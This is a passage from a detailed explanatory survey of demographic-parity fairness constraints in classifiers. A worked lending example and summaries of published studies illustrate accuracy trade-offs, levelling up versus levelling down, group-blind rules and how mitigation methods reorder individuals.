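| Stage | Approval rates | Gap, in points | Ratio | TPR | TNR | Overall accuracy |
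|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80% / 35% | 45 | 0.44 | 92.9% / 68.8% | 50% / 87.5% | 80% |
| After group B's 0.4 band | 80% / 55% | 25 | 0.69 | 92.9% / 88.8% | 50% / 67.5% | 78% |
| Four-fifths ratio | 68.7% / 55% | 13.7 | 0.80 | 81.6% / 88.8% | 61.3% / 67.5% | 75.7% |
| Five-point gap | 60% / 55% | 5 | 0.92 | 72.9% / 88.8% | 70% / 67.5% | 74% |
| Full parity | 55% / 55% | 0 | 1.00 | 67.9% / 88.8% | 75% / 67.5% | 73% |

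Closing the first 20 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 2 points. Closing the remaining 25 lowers it by another 5, twice as much per point. The accuracy lost in closing the next point is the t in the threshold formula, and it can only go up because the lender always starts with the changes that reduce accuracy least. Meeting the four-fifths ratio lowers accuracy by a little over 4 points, compared with 7 for full parity.

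The TPRs are equal partway along this path, when the gap in approval rates is about 21 points and the lender has lost less than 3 points of accuracy. Each step before that point narrows the gap between the two groups' TPRs, and each step after it widens the gap again, in group B's favour. A regulator that wanted good borrowers in both groups to have equal chances of approval would stop well short of the four-fifths ratio here.

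Menon and Williamson proved that whenever fairness is measured by the difference between approval rates, the curve of lost accuracy against fairness is convex, so each further point of fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The curve can be a straight line. In one of their examples, the applicant's data determine the outcome with certainty, so each changed decision adds exactly one error and the accuracy lost per point stays constant, as it does for the perfect lender. When they replaced the certain outcomes with probabilities, the curve bent upwards.

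They also caution that the proof does not apply to the ratio of approval rates. In the example, raising the ratio from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only about 1.2. Group B's approval rate stays at 55%, so group A's has to fall from 68.75% to 61.1% in the first step and then to 55% in the second, which requires fewer additional refusals. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed can therefore rise even as the accuracy lost per step in the ratio falls.

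Testing for parity with a ratio instead of a gap also changes the thresholds, although Lipton and colleagues proved that the best rule still gives each group one threshold. With a ratio of 0.8, refusing another 1% of group A does 0.8 times as much towards passing the test as approving another 1% of group B, so the formula multiplies group A's shift by 0.8. In the example, group A's threshold is still 0.7, on the band where the lender draws lots, and group B's is 0.25 instead of 0.3. The lower threshold doesn't affect group B's applicants, because none of them score between 0.25 and 0.3.

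Menon and Williamson show that demographic parity also reduces accuracy less when applicants' group is hard to predict from their data, or when the people whose group is easy to predict are not the ones the unconstrained classifier clearly accepts or rejects. If repayment and group membership are strongly correlated, the unconstrained classifier's acceptance rates differ widely between groups, and closing the gap requires changing many decisions.

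### When the scores change too

TPR and TNR are guaranteed to move in opposite directions only if the lender leaves the scores unchanged. With the same scores, a higher threshold can't approve anyone who was refused before, so the TPR can't rise and the TNR can't fall. But many methods enforce parity by changing the training data or the model, which can also change the order of applicants. TPR and TNR can then both fall in the same group if the new scores separate good borrowers from bad risks less well, or both rise if they separate them better.

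Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models whose internal representation of a person had nearly the same distribution in each group. Any decision that depends only on that representation comes close to demographic parity. To widen the difference in base rates, they removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. On the Adult data, the 1994 census records that Zhao and Gordon also used, the gap in approval rates fell from 40 points to 4, while the equalised-odds gap, which measures how far error rates differ between groups, rose from 28 points to 40.

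The models also became worse at ranking people. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Group thresholds can't cause this kind of decline, because they keep the order of people within each group.

Among the other datasets, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.19 on the five with tabular records, but by only 0.01 on two chest X-ray tasks. The equalised-odds gap also narrowed on the X-rays and on one set of criminal records. Parikh and colleagues note that none of their methods removed all trace of group membership, so these results are for approximate parity. They recommend aligning the representations separately among people with the same outcome, which aims at equalised odds. On the tabular data, this usually lowered AUROC by no more than 0.03.

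Parity can also fail without any change to the model. Suppose group B's base rate rises from 40% to 50%, while good borrowers and bad risks in the group each keep the same spread of scores. The example lender's TPR and TNR in group B stay at 88.8% and 67.5%, but its approval rate there rises from 55% to 60.6%, so it no longer has parity. Parikh and colleagues saw the same effect in a model trained on groups with equal base rates. As they widened the difference in base rates in the test data, the gap in approval rates grew from 2 points to 19.

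### What happened to each group in benchmark tests

Benchmark studies often report only the difference between groups, which can narrow because one group does better or because the other does worse. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) is an exception. It applied nine methods for reducing bias, and 50 combinations of them, to logistic regression models on four datasets. On the Adult data, a positive prediction is a predicted income above $50,000, and men are the better-treated group.

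Thirteen of the methods and combinations narrowed the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates, which are one minus the TPR. Ten of those thirteen raised the false-negative rate for at least one group. In five of the ten, women's rate fell and men's rose, as would happen with parity thresholds. Only three lowered the rate for both groups, which parity thresholds cannot do because one group's threshold always rises. Ghai and colleagues report changes from the unadjusted model, not the rates themselves. They also selected the thirteen for narrowing the false-negative gap, and some of the methods target criteria other than parity, so the counts are better evidence of the direction of the changes than of how much parity worsens the rates.

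Across all four datasets, the true-positive rate was more likely to fall in the better-treated group, and the true-negative rate was more likely to fall in the other group. The gap in approval rates was 12 points without intervention and 5 points with two methods applied in sequence.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that six ways of adjusting a model's finished scores moved false positives and false negatives between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, where the model predicts which students will succeed so that advisers can contact the others, and simulated a college that buys its software from a vendor and can't change the model. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to define disadvantage.

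In this setting, a false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list, so a higher rate of positive predictions can leave a group with less help.

### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

When a method loses accuracy under parity, some of the loss is unavoidable and some comes from the method. Separating the two requires an estimate of the best possible result, which Sharma and colleagues compute using only each person's score and group. They use half of the scores to compute the group thresholds for a given t, with the formula above, and the other half to estimate the error rate and the gap in approval rates that those thresholds produce. Repeating this for different values of t traces the curve of error rate against approval gap, from no constraint to full parity.

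They tested the method on artificial data, a set of images with labels from many people, and the Adult data. Averaged over five runs, their curve had lower error at a given gap than almost all the existing methods they compared it with. The exception was the MIFPO algorithm, which computes a different lower bound that real classifiers may be unable to reach. Several existing methods were also less accurate than the best unconstrained classifier at levels of fairness where the constraint should not have reduced accuracy, so at least that part of their loss was avoidable.

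On the Adult data the scores came from a logistic regression, so the curve gives the best trade-off available with those scores. A model that predicted income better could beat it. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) kept the group thresholds of FairBayes but first retrained the model's internal features so that more people fell close to the decision boundary that applies under full parity. In their tests on real datasets, this consistently gave a better trade-off than FairBayes alone. It also did about as well as methods that build the constraint into training, which require retraining each time the tolerance changes.

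## Where the shared refusal rate settles: levelling up and levelling down

Any shared refusal rate satisfies demographic parity, even 0% or 100%. The lender with four score bands arrived at 45% because it was maximising accuracy, and with a different goal it would have arrived at a different rate.

### Three ways to reach parity

The lender started with refusal rates of 20% in group A and 65% in group B. Levelling up approves more people in group B until its refusal rate is also 20%, and leaves group A's decisions unchanged. Levelling down refuses more people in group A until its rate is also 65%, and leaves group B's decisions unchanged. The accuracy-maximising route changes decisions in both groups. The table gives the results, with group A's figure first in each pair.

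| | Levelling up | Maximising accuracy | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate in both groups | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| TPR | 92.9% / 95% | 67.9% / 88.8% | 45% / 68.8% |
| TNR | 50% / 30% | 75% / 67.5% | 88.3% / 87.5% |
| Accuracy within the group | 80% / 56% | 70% / 76% | 58% / 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 73% | 69% |
| Good borrowers approved | 1,030 | 830 | 590 |
| Bad risks approved | 570 | 270 | 110 |

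To level up, the lender approves 450 more people in group B. It takes all 200 from the 0.4 band and must draw the other 250 by lottery from the 0.1 band. Only 25 of those 250 would repay. Group B's TPR rises to 95%, but its TNR falls to 30%, and more than half of its approved borrowers would default.

The lender levels down by refusing everyone in group A's 0.7 band and 100 people in its 0.9 band, 90 of whom would repay, while nobody in group B gains a loan. Group A's TPR falls to 45%, so a group A applicant who would repay is more likely to be refused than to get a loan.

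Levelling up and levelling down have almost the same overall accuracy, even though levelling up approves 440 more good borrowers and 460 more bad risks. Each extra good borrower approved adds one correct decision and each extra bad risk removes one, so levelling up makes only 20 fewer correct decisions.

### How fairness tools pick a rate

Published methods for enforcing parity also produce different overall rates. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied several of them to a neural network trained on the Adult data. The unadjusted model predicted a high income for 24.7% of people. A method from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that sets a threshold for each group reduced this to 16.7%. Another, which reverses the model's least confident predictions, raised it to 39.3%.

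In the same tests, a method that re-encodes the data reduced the gap between men and women to half a point by predicting a high income for only 0.5% of people. Its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 72.8% for the method that predicted a high income for 39.3%. About three-quarters of people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for nearly everyone is usually right. Anyone comparing the two methods on accuracy and gap size alone would prefer the re-encoding method.

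In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell attribute this outcome to how developers select models. Demographic parity doesn't set the shared refusal rate, so developers take the most accurate model that satisfies parity. That model usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, as in the running example. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both toolkits narrowed the gap between men and women in this way.

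They then tested a "minimum rate constraint" on the Adult data, again with a separate threshold for each group. This constraint requires every group's rate of positive predictions to be at least some chosen level, so lowering men's rate does not help to meet it. Under ordinary parity, men's rate fell steadily as the constraint tightened. Under the minimum rate constraint, women's rate rose with the minimum until it equalled men's, and after that both rose together. This reached parity without reducing men's rate, but it reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. These results come from the data used to choose the thresholds, because results on new data were noisier. They show how the constraint behaves, but not how closely it would hold for new applicants.

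The running example shows where the extra cost comes from. Suppose the lender must approve at least a given share of each group:

| Minimum approval rate | Approval rates, A / B | Ratio | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80% / 35% | 0.44 | 80% |
| 55% | 80% / 55% | 0.69 | 78% |
| 64% | 80% / 64% | 0.80 | 74.4% |
| 80% | 80% / 80% | 1.00 | 68% |

With a minimum approval rate of 55%, group B has the same approval rate as under accuracy-maximising parity, group A loses nothing, and the lender keeps 5 more points of accuracy. However, a 25-point gap in approval rates remains. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same benefits on the Adult data when they set the minimum at the rate that ordinary parity gave women. A minimum of 64% satisfies the four-fifths rule, but is 1.3 points less accurate than the most accurate way to satisfy it, which refuses more people in group A. At full parity,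 sparing group A loses 5 more points of accuracy than accuracy-maximising parity, because the lender has to approve people in group B whom it gives a 90% chance of defaulting.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell later helped build *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that lets developers set a minimum rate for every group, or enforce demographic parity with an added condition that rules out levelling down.

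### The argument against levelling down

The objection is older than machine learning. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit used it against the view that equality is good in itself. If it is, then abolishing public housing would improve matters in at least one respect, since nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Most people find it hard to see what has improved. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to classifiers, and their argument has roughly these steps:

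1. Enforcing parity while maximising accuracy makes the better-treated group worse off, and its loss is not what produces the other group's gain.
2. The members of that group lose something of real value, such as a loan or an early diagnosis.
3. A loss that helps nobody directly is justified only if equality matters more than anything else, or if the loss has some indirect benefit.
4. Few egalitarians believe that equality is all that matters. Most also care how well off people are.
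5. Developers of fair classifiers rarely name an indirect benefit, and their usual reports, which give only the gap between groups, hide the loss.

They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning as developers now practise it. Their main example is a system that flags patients at risk of lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can flag more Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary checks. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

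They add that equal treatment can be an insult. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court let the closure stand in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure denied Black and white residents alike the use of public pools, but it also showed that the city would rather have none than let them swim together.

The step about wasted losses is the most open to dispute in lending. If the example lender can fund any loan it likes, the 250 extra refusals in group A on the accuracy-maximising route don't make any approvals in group B possible, so they count as levelling down. But without them, the lender would have to approve 250 more people in group B to reach parity, and 225 of them would default. Every route to parity harms someone, and levelling up shifts the harm from group A's applicants to the lender and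 to borrowers who can't repay.

A loan is also less clearly a benefit than a cancer diagnosis. In *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, including Mittelstadt and Russell, ask why a decision-maker should not accept everyone if refusal is a harm. One of their answers is that a failed loan can bankrupt the borrower as well as the lender, and an unnecessary medical test can injure the patient.

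Experiments give some support to the claim that the losses are avoidable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 prediction tasks with tabular data. The methods greatly raised the worse-treated group's approval rate in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and greatly lowered the better-treated group's rate in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier work on images and text, by contrast, found that fairness methods often lowered performance for some groups without helping any. Chen and colleagues then applied the best method to the worse-treated group alone. That group gained, the other group kept what it had, and overall accuracy stayed close to what the method achieved when applied to everyone. The overall approval rate was only about one point higher on average. However, these methods usually narrow the gap without closing it, and in the running example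 the drawback of sparing group A is small until the gap is nearly closed.

Meta's system for delivering housing ads, which is in everyday use, is a clearer case of levelling down. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts delivery so that each group's share of an ad's impressions roughly matches its share of eligible users. This is a form of parity in which the "positive" outcome is seeing the ad. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20, and turned the adjustment on for one ad in each pair. The adjustment reduced the racial mismatch from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 relevant pairs.

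Ads adjusted to balance their audiences reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. Imana and colleagues found that in four of six tests of a hair-product ad that Meta's system tends to show to Black women, the adjusted version reached fewer people in both groups. The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference in any single test. Imana and colleagues also split the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did and cost advertisers less, so the loss was not an inevitable result of balancing the audience. They point out that the settlement doesn't require the total audience to stay the same size. It also counts how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times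 to one woman would pass as perfectly balanced.

### When lowering a group's rate is defensible

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a decision-maker may sometimes lower the better-treated group's rate. The simplest case is when the good is scarce. For example, a university with a fixed number of places can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another.

Goethals and colleagues prove that when the number of approvals is capped, levelling up as far as possible produces equality. Levelling up as far as possible means making the worst-treated group's approval rate as high as it can be. As long as one group's rate is higher than another's, moving some approvals to the lower group raises the minimum. The minimum is therefore highest when the rates are equal and no approvals are left over.

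Suppose the example lender can fund exactly the 1,150 loans it made under a single threshold. Parity then means approving 57.5% of each group. This moves 225 loans from group A to group B and gives an overall accuracy of 72.5%. The accuracy-maximising version of parity makes only 1,100 loans. With a fixed budget, Goethals and colleagues would count the 50 unmade loans as levelling down, but not the 225 that moved between groups.

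The approval budget can also grow, and Goethals and colleagues give an upper limit on the growth needed for parity. If the worse-treated group makes up a share g of applicants and the overall approval rate is r, levelling up to parity requires approving at most an extra g · r / (1 − g) of all applicants. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, with an overall approval rate of 30%, the limit is 3.3% of all applicants. For two groups of equal size, the limit is too loose to be useful. Equal TPRs have no comparable limit, because a badly trained model may have to approve nearly everyone in a group before it reaches the few who would repay.

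Equal shares aren't always best when a resource is scarce. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give the example of ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when there are only forty units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save them. The case for equalising approval rates is stronger when each approval is useful by itself, like a loan or a university place.

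Levelling down is also defensible when it removes an unjustified entrenched advantage. If a university admits only graduates of schools that once took only boys, dropping that rule will lower men's admission rate, but men had no good claim to the advantage they lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues also mention funding for college sport, where the most prestigious men's programmes get far more than others and a college could not afford to fund every team at that level. Levelling down can also serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county meant this as a temporary step towards extending marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way.

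Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that current fairness methods can rely on these justifications. A classifier usually has no information about how many loans are available or how a group gained its advantage. The person who deploys it may know both, so the justification has to come from outside the model.

Hertweck and colleagues reply that a minimum rate leaves two moral questions unanswered. The first is which rate should have a minimum. A minimum approval rate and a minimum TPR protect different people, just as demographic parity and equal opportunity do. The second is whether a gap between groups that both meet the minimum is unjust. If the minimum is 90%, and 100% of one group and 90% of another have enough of something, some people will see nothing wrong and others will see evidence of discrimination.

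A third position keeps the aim of equality but rules out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a rule that combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which its outcome may not fall. If group A's baseline is its original approval rate of 80%, the most accurate way to satisfy the rule is to level up, which gives 68% accuracy. Anyone who wants equal rates without lowering group A's has to accept that accuracy or find a better model.

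### One tool on eight evaluations

Most of these arguments assume that somebody chose the shared rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows that the rate can move a long way as a side effect of the software's settings. Narla ran Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which gives each group its own thresholds and sometimes randomises between them, on eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law-school data, consumer loans, farm loans, a benchmark collection, healthcare and school grades. Each evaluation used two or three standard models, giving 21 combinations of model and dataset.

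The tool narrowed the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. It also narrowed the gap in two of the remaining three combinations, all of which came from the healthcare data. Narla suggests measuring the gap first and intervening only where it is large.

The consumer loans come from Lending Club, a US online lender, and the groups are income quartiles. A positive prediction means default, so a flagged borrower corresponds to a refused applicant. Before the adjustment, one of the models flagged the lowest-income quartile 2.78 times as often as the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model had gone from flagging under 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% in every quartile, including the lowest-income one, although only 20% of the borrowers in the data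 defaulted.

Most of that rise may come from a change in what the models were optimised for, rather than from parity. Narla's unadjusted models used the usual threshold of 50%, while the tool was set to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR. With no parity constraint, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the base rate, the score at which approving one more person raises the TPR as much as it lowers the TNR. With 80% of Lending Club's borrowers repaying, the model would refuse anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying, instead of less than 50%. Narla did not run a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, so the study can't separate the two effects. The same problem affects its accuracy figures, including losses of about 15 points for two of the three models on the benchmark law-school data.

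The switch also helps to explain why the tool seemed to widen gaps that were already small. On the farm loans, a model that flagged about 2% of businesses could hardly have had a large gap, and its gap was 0.9 points. After the adjustment it flagged between 16% and 19% of each type of business, and the gap was 3.1 points. Two of the three cases where the gap widened come from this dataset, and in the third the gap grew only from 1.8 points to 1.9. These cases are weak evidence that parity constraints backfire on models that are already nearly fair.

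The figure of 9 out of 14 understates the evidence for large gaps. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups whatever their size, and one test set contained a single Native American defendant. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. The one exception was a random forest, a type of model that fits its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on that data work badly on new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7, whereas the original procedure had raised it to 36.3.

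Five of the 14 combinations use the same law-school records because two of the eight evaluations share a dataset. If those records are counted once, the success rate is 6 in 11 or 7 in 12 before the correction for small groups, and 10 in 11 or 11 in 12 after it.

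## Which individuals change sides within a group

A lender that sets the same refusal rate for every group must still choose whom to refuse. Two lenders can both refuse 45% of each group but refuse quite different people, and so have different TPRs and TNRs.

### By score or by lottery

To reach 45%, the lender with four score bands has to approve another 200 people in group B. It had refused 650 there, 125 of whom would repay. The most accurate choice is the 200 with the highest scores, the whole 0.4 band, of whom 80 would repay. If the lender instead drew 200 at random from the 650, about 38 would repay. If it took all 200 from the 0.1 band, 20 would repay.

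| How the lender picks the 200 | Share of the 200 who would default | TPR in group B | TNR in group B | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60% | 88.8% | 67.5% | 76% |
| Lottery among the refused | 81% | 78.4% | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Only the 0.1 band | 90% | 73.8% | 57.5% | 64% |

Group B's refusal rate is 45% in every row, so an auditor who checks only parity can't tell these lenders apart. When the refusal rate is fixed, if TPR falls, so does TNR. Choosing group A's 250 new refusals at random from the 800 people the lender had approved gives a TPR of 63.8% instead of 67.9% and a TNR of 65.6% instead of 75%. Parity had already lowered overall accuracy from 80% to 73%, and choosing at random in both groups lowers it by another 7 points, to 66%.

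Dwork and colleagues note that even a business with no hostile intent can give a group a bad track record if it picks the group's members at random. In the example, 35.5% of group B's borrowers default if the lender selects by score, 43% if it uses the lottery and 46% if it takes the bottom band. Anyone who later looks only at default rates will think group B is riskier if the lender used the lottery or the bottom band, although the applicants are the same in all three cases.

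Parity for a group also guarantees nothing for its subgroups. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it, and to people outside the group who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but most of the people who click on it may come from the first group.

One widely used method for equalising TPR and TNR calculates how many predictions to reverse in each group, then picks the people at random. As Goethals and colleagues point out in *Reranking individuals*, someone with a very high score can lose a positive prediction this way while someone with a very low score gains one, and a second run would pick different people.

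### When the rule can't use the group

Selecting by score within each group requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. If the law forbids that, or the lender has no record of the group, it can use a group-blind method. Training uses everyone's group to search for a model that satisfies parity, but the finished model receives only the other features.

*An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) explains two easy cases. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any rule based on them satisfies parity. If the features reveal the group with certainty, a blind rule, which doesn't take the group as an input, can do whatever a rule that does can do. Lipton and colleagues think a blind rule in the second case deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly.

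In most real data, the features give only a partial clue to a person's group. Chzhen and Schreuder write that a blind rule then has to "guess" each person's group, at the expense of people who resemble the other group. They built a blind rule that satisfies parity and keeps the average correction equally large in both groups, but argued against using it in practice because of this guessing.

Suppose the example lender sees each applicant's score and district but not their group. In every score band, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south, and district doesn't predict repayment among applicants with the same score. The most accurate blind rule under parity then uses district as a stand-in for group. The lender approves only the 0.9 band in the north, but in the south it approves the top three bands and about a fifth of the 0.1 band, chosen by lottery. This rule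 refuses 45.6% of each group.

| | One threshold for everyone | Group thresholds | Group-blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, A / B | 20% / 65% | 45% / 45% | 45.6% / 45.6% |
| TPR, A / B | 92.9% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 88.8% | 66.1% / 79.6% |
| TNR, A / B | 50% / 87.5% | 75% / 67.5% | 72.8% / 62.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 73% | 68.7% |

The blind rule takes loans away from 40 people in group B who live in the north and have a score of 0.7, though 28 of them would repay. It approves about 74 people in group B who live in the south and have a score of 0.1, of whom about 67 would default. Another 24 people in group A gain a loan because they live in the south. Group B's TPR and TNR are only slightly better under the blind rule than under the lottery. Group thresholds never take a loan away from anyone in group B, because that group's threshold only goes down.

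The example is typical of such rules. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proved that for two groups the best blind prediction under parity depends on two quantities, the best prediction without any fairness constraint and an estimate of the person's group. The estimate compares how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group, relative to the groups' sizes. Lipton and colleagues had conjectured from simulations that blind methods rely on such an estimate, and earlier work had proved it for yes-or-no decisions. Divol and Gaucher extended the result to predictions on a scale, such as a salary.

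They also proved that the best blind rule, unlike group thresholds, does not in general keep people in their original order. A lender using the best blind rule can also approve someone it refused when it was approving more people, which cannot happen with group thresholds.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a blind rule is never more accurate than group thresholds with the same approval rate in each group. Group thresholds approve the highest scorers in each group, up to that group's share. A blind rule with the same shares either approves exactly the same people or replaces some of them with lower scorers from the same group. The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying, though Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that small or unrepresentative datasets make those chances hard to estimate. The theorem does not give the size of the loss in accuracy, which may be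 zero.

The loss can be extreme for some types of model. Chzhen and Schreuder describe two groups whose features are normally distributed with different means, where one group has twice the variance of the other. A linear model that doesn't take group membership as an input can produce the same distribution of predictions in both groups only by giving everyone the same prediction. If group membership is an input, some linear models can meet this condition and still be useful.

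Lipton and colleagues observe that a group-blind classifier constrained to demographic parity performs better if it has features that predict the group, even if those features have nothing to do with the outcome. A lender using such a classifier would therefore have a reason to collect them.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

To show the effect, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer had hired men far more often. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. The researchers then trained a group-blind method on these records, with hair length among the features.

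The method came close to parity, with women hired at 105% of men's rate, by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, because their hair was short, and it hired several men with too little experience because theirs was long. Lipton and colleagues accept that no sensible employer would use hair length. They chose an obviously irrelevant feature to show what happens with less obvious ones.

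Their second experiment used real applications from about 9,000 people who applied over 11 years to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Faculty reviewers had rated each applicant as above or below the bar, and the shares of men and women rated above it were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers therefore introduced a bias by changing the labels of 25% of the women rated above the bar to rejections. They then trained two models on the altered labels, one without any constraint and one with the same group-blind method.

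A model trained to predict gender from the other features had an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, but this weak link was enough to affect who was rejected. Of the 43 students whom only the blind method rejected, 5 were women, and all 5 had features more typical of male applicants. These women lost their places under a constraint meant to undo a bias against women. Five is a small sample, and Lipton and colleagues do not report how many of the 43 the faculty had originally rated above the bar.

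Group thresholds also came closer to parity. Without a constraint, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The blind method raised this ratio to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, consider which women gain. An applicant's subfield was one of the clues to gender, so a gender-blind method favours applicants in subfields that women already choose more often, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Women in the subfields with the fewest women do worse than before, and if future applicants notice, the rule could steer women away from those subfields.

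Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. On one, the blind method reached parity on its own. On the other four, group thresholds got much closer to parity at the same accuracy. In predicting whether income exceeds $50,000, for example, women's rate of positive predictions was 31% of men's without a constraint, 29% with the blind method and 53% with group thresholds. On a credit card dataset, the blind method lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and moved slightly further from parity. They attribute that failure to the method's approximations, so the results reflect the weaknesses of one algorithm as well as the disadvantage of blindness.

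### How much the order changes

Group-aware methods, like group-blind ones, can reorder people within a group. Goethals and colleagues measured how much the order changes, using seven mitigation methods, a neural network and five datasets. The datasets cover US incomes, US defendants, occupations in the Dutch census, US law students and Portuguese school pupils.

They ranked people by score before and after each method and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of people that kept their order minus the share that changed order, so it ranges from 1 for an unchanged ranking to −1 for a reversed one. A tau of 0.78 means 11% of pairs swapped places. Three of the seven methods adjust only the final decisions, so the scores and their ranking don't change. The table shows the other four, with the protected group's figure first in each pair of figures.

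| Method | Incomes | Defendants | Dutch census | Law students | School pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encodes each record to hide the group | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.53 | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| Edits features to weaken their link with the group | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Trains against an adversary that predicts the group | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
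| Builds a chosen fairness measure into training | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.79 | −0.87 / −0.74 | 0.84 / 0.79 |

On the income and Dutch data, re-encoding ranked the people within each group in an order almost unrelated to the original one. The AUROC within each group fell to about 0.50, so the new order predicted outcomes no better than chance. The negative figures for law students look more like an error than a reshuffle. That model had an AUROC of 0.12, and reversing its scores would give 0.88, the same as the original model, so the software may have scored the wrong outcome.

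Changing the order of individuals within a group can make the ranking better or worse. On the income data, the adversarial method raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men. On the school data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.76 in the protected group. Goethals and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuned versions of the methods might change the order less.

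Preserving the ranking within each group does not keep the groups' TPRs close. Goethals and colleagues also ran Fairlearn's threshold optimiser. On the income data, it cut the gap in approval rates from 26 points to 0.5 and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 79.3%, while the gap in TPR grew from 13.9 points to 36.8. On all five datasets, the approval gap shrank, accuracy fell by between 1 and 5 points, and the TPR gap widened.

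Methods with similar accuracy and parity can also change the predictions of different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tuned several methods to similar accuracy and similar parity on five datasets. For each method, they listed the people whose prediction differed from the original model's. Of the people on at least one list, less than 9% were on every list, and on one credit dataset less than 2% were. A single method that changes very different predictions from the rest can bring this share close to zero, but the result does show that the methods did not all change the same people's predictions.

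The same method may change different people's predictions each time it is trained. Krco and colleagues trained each parity method ten times on the same data. On the income data, one method that enforces parity during training changed 18.9% of predictions on average, but only 0.06% of people had a changed prediction in all ten runs. The threshold optimiser changed 8.6% on average, and 8.5% of people had a changed prediction in every run. A lender using the first method could therefore refuse an applicant because of which training run it kept, rather than because of their score.

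### When a new order is the right one

All of this counts against reordering only if the original order was right. In a theorem by Goethals and colleagues, each person has a fair chance of a positive outcome, free of bias in the records, but the model's scores come from biased records. One threshold per group on those scores can produce the best decisions according to the fair chances if and only if the scores rank people within each group in the same order as the fair chances do.

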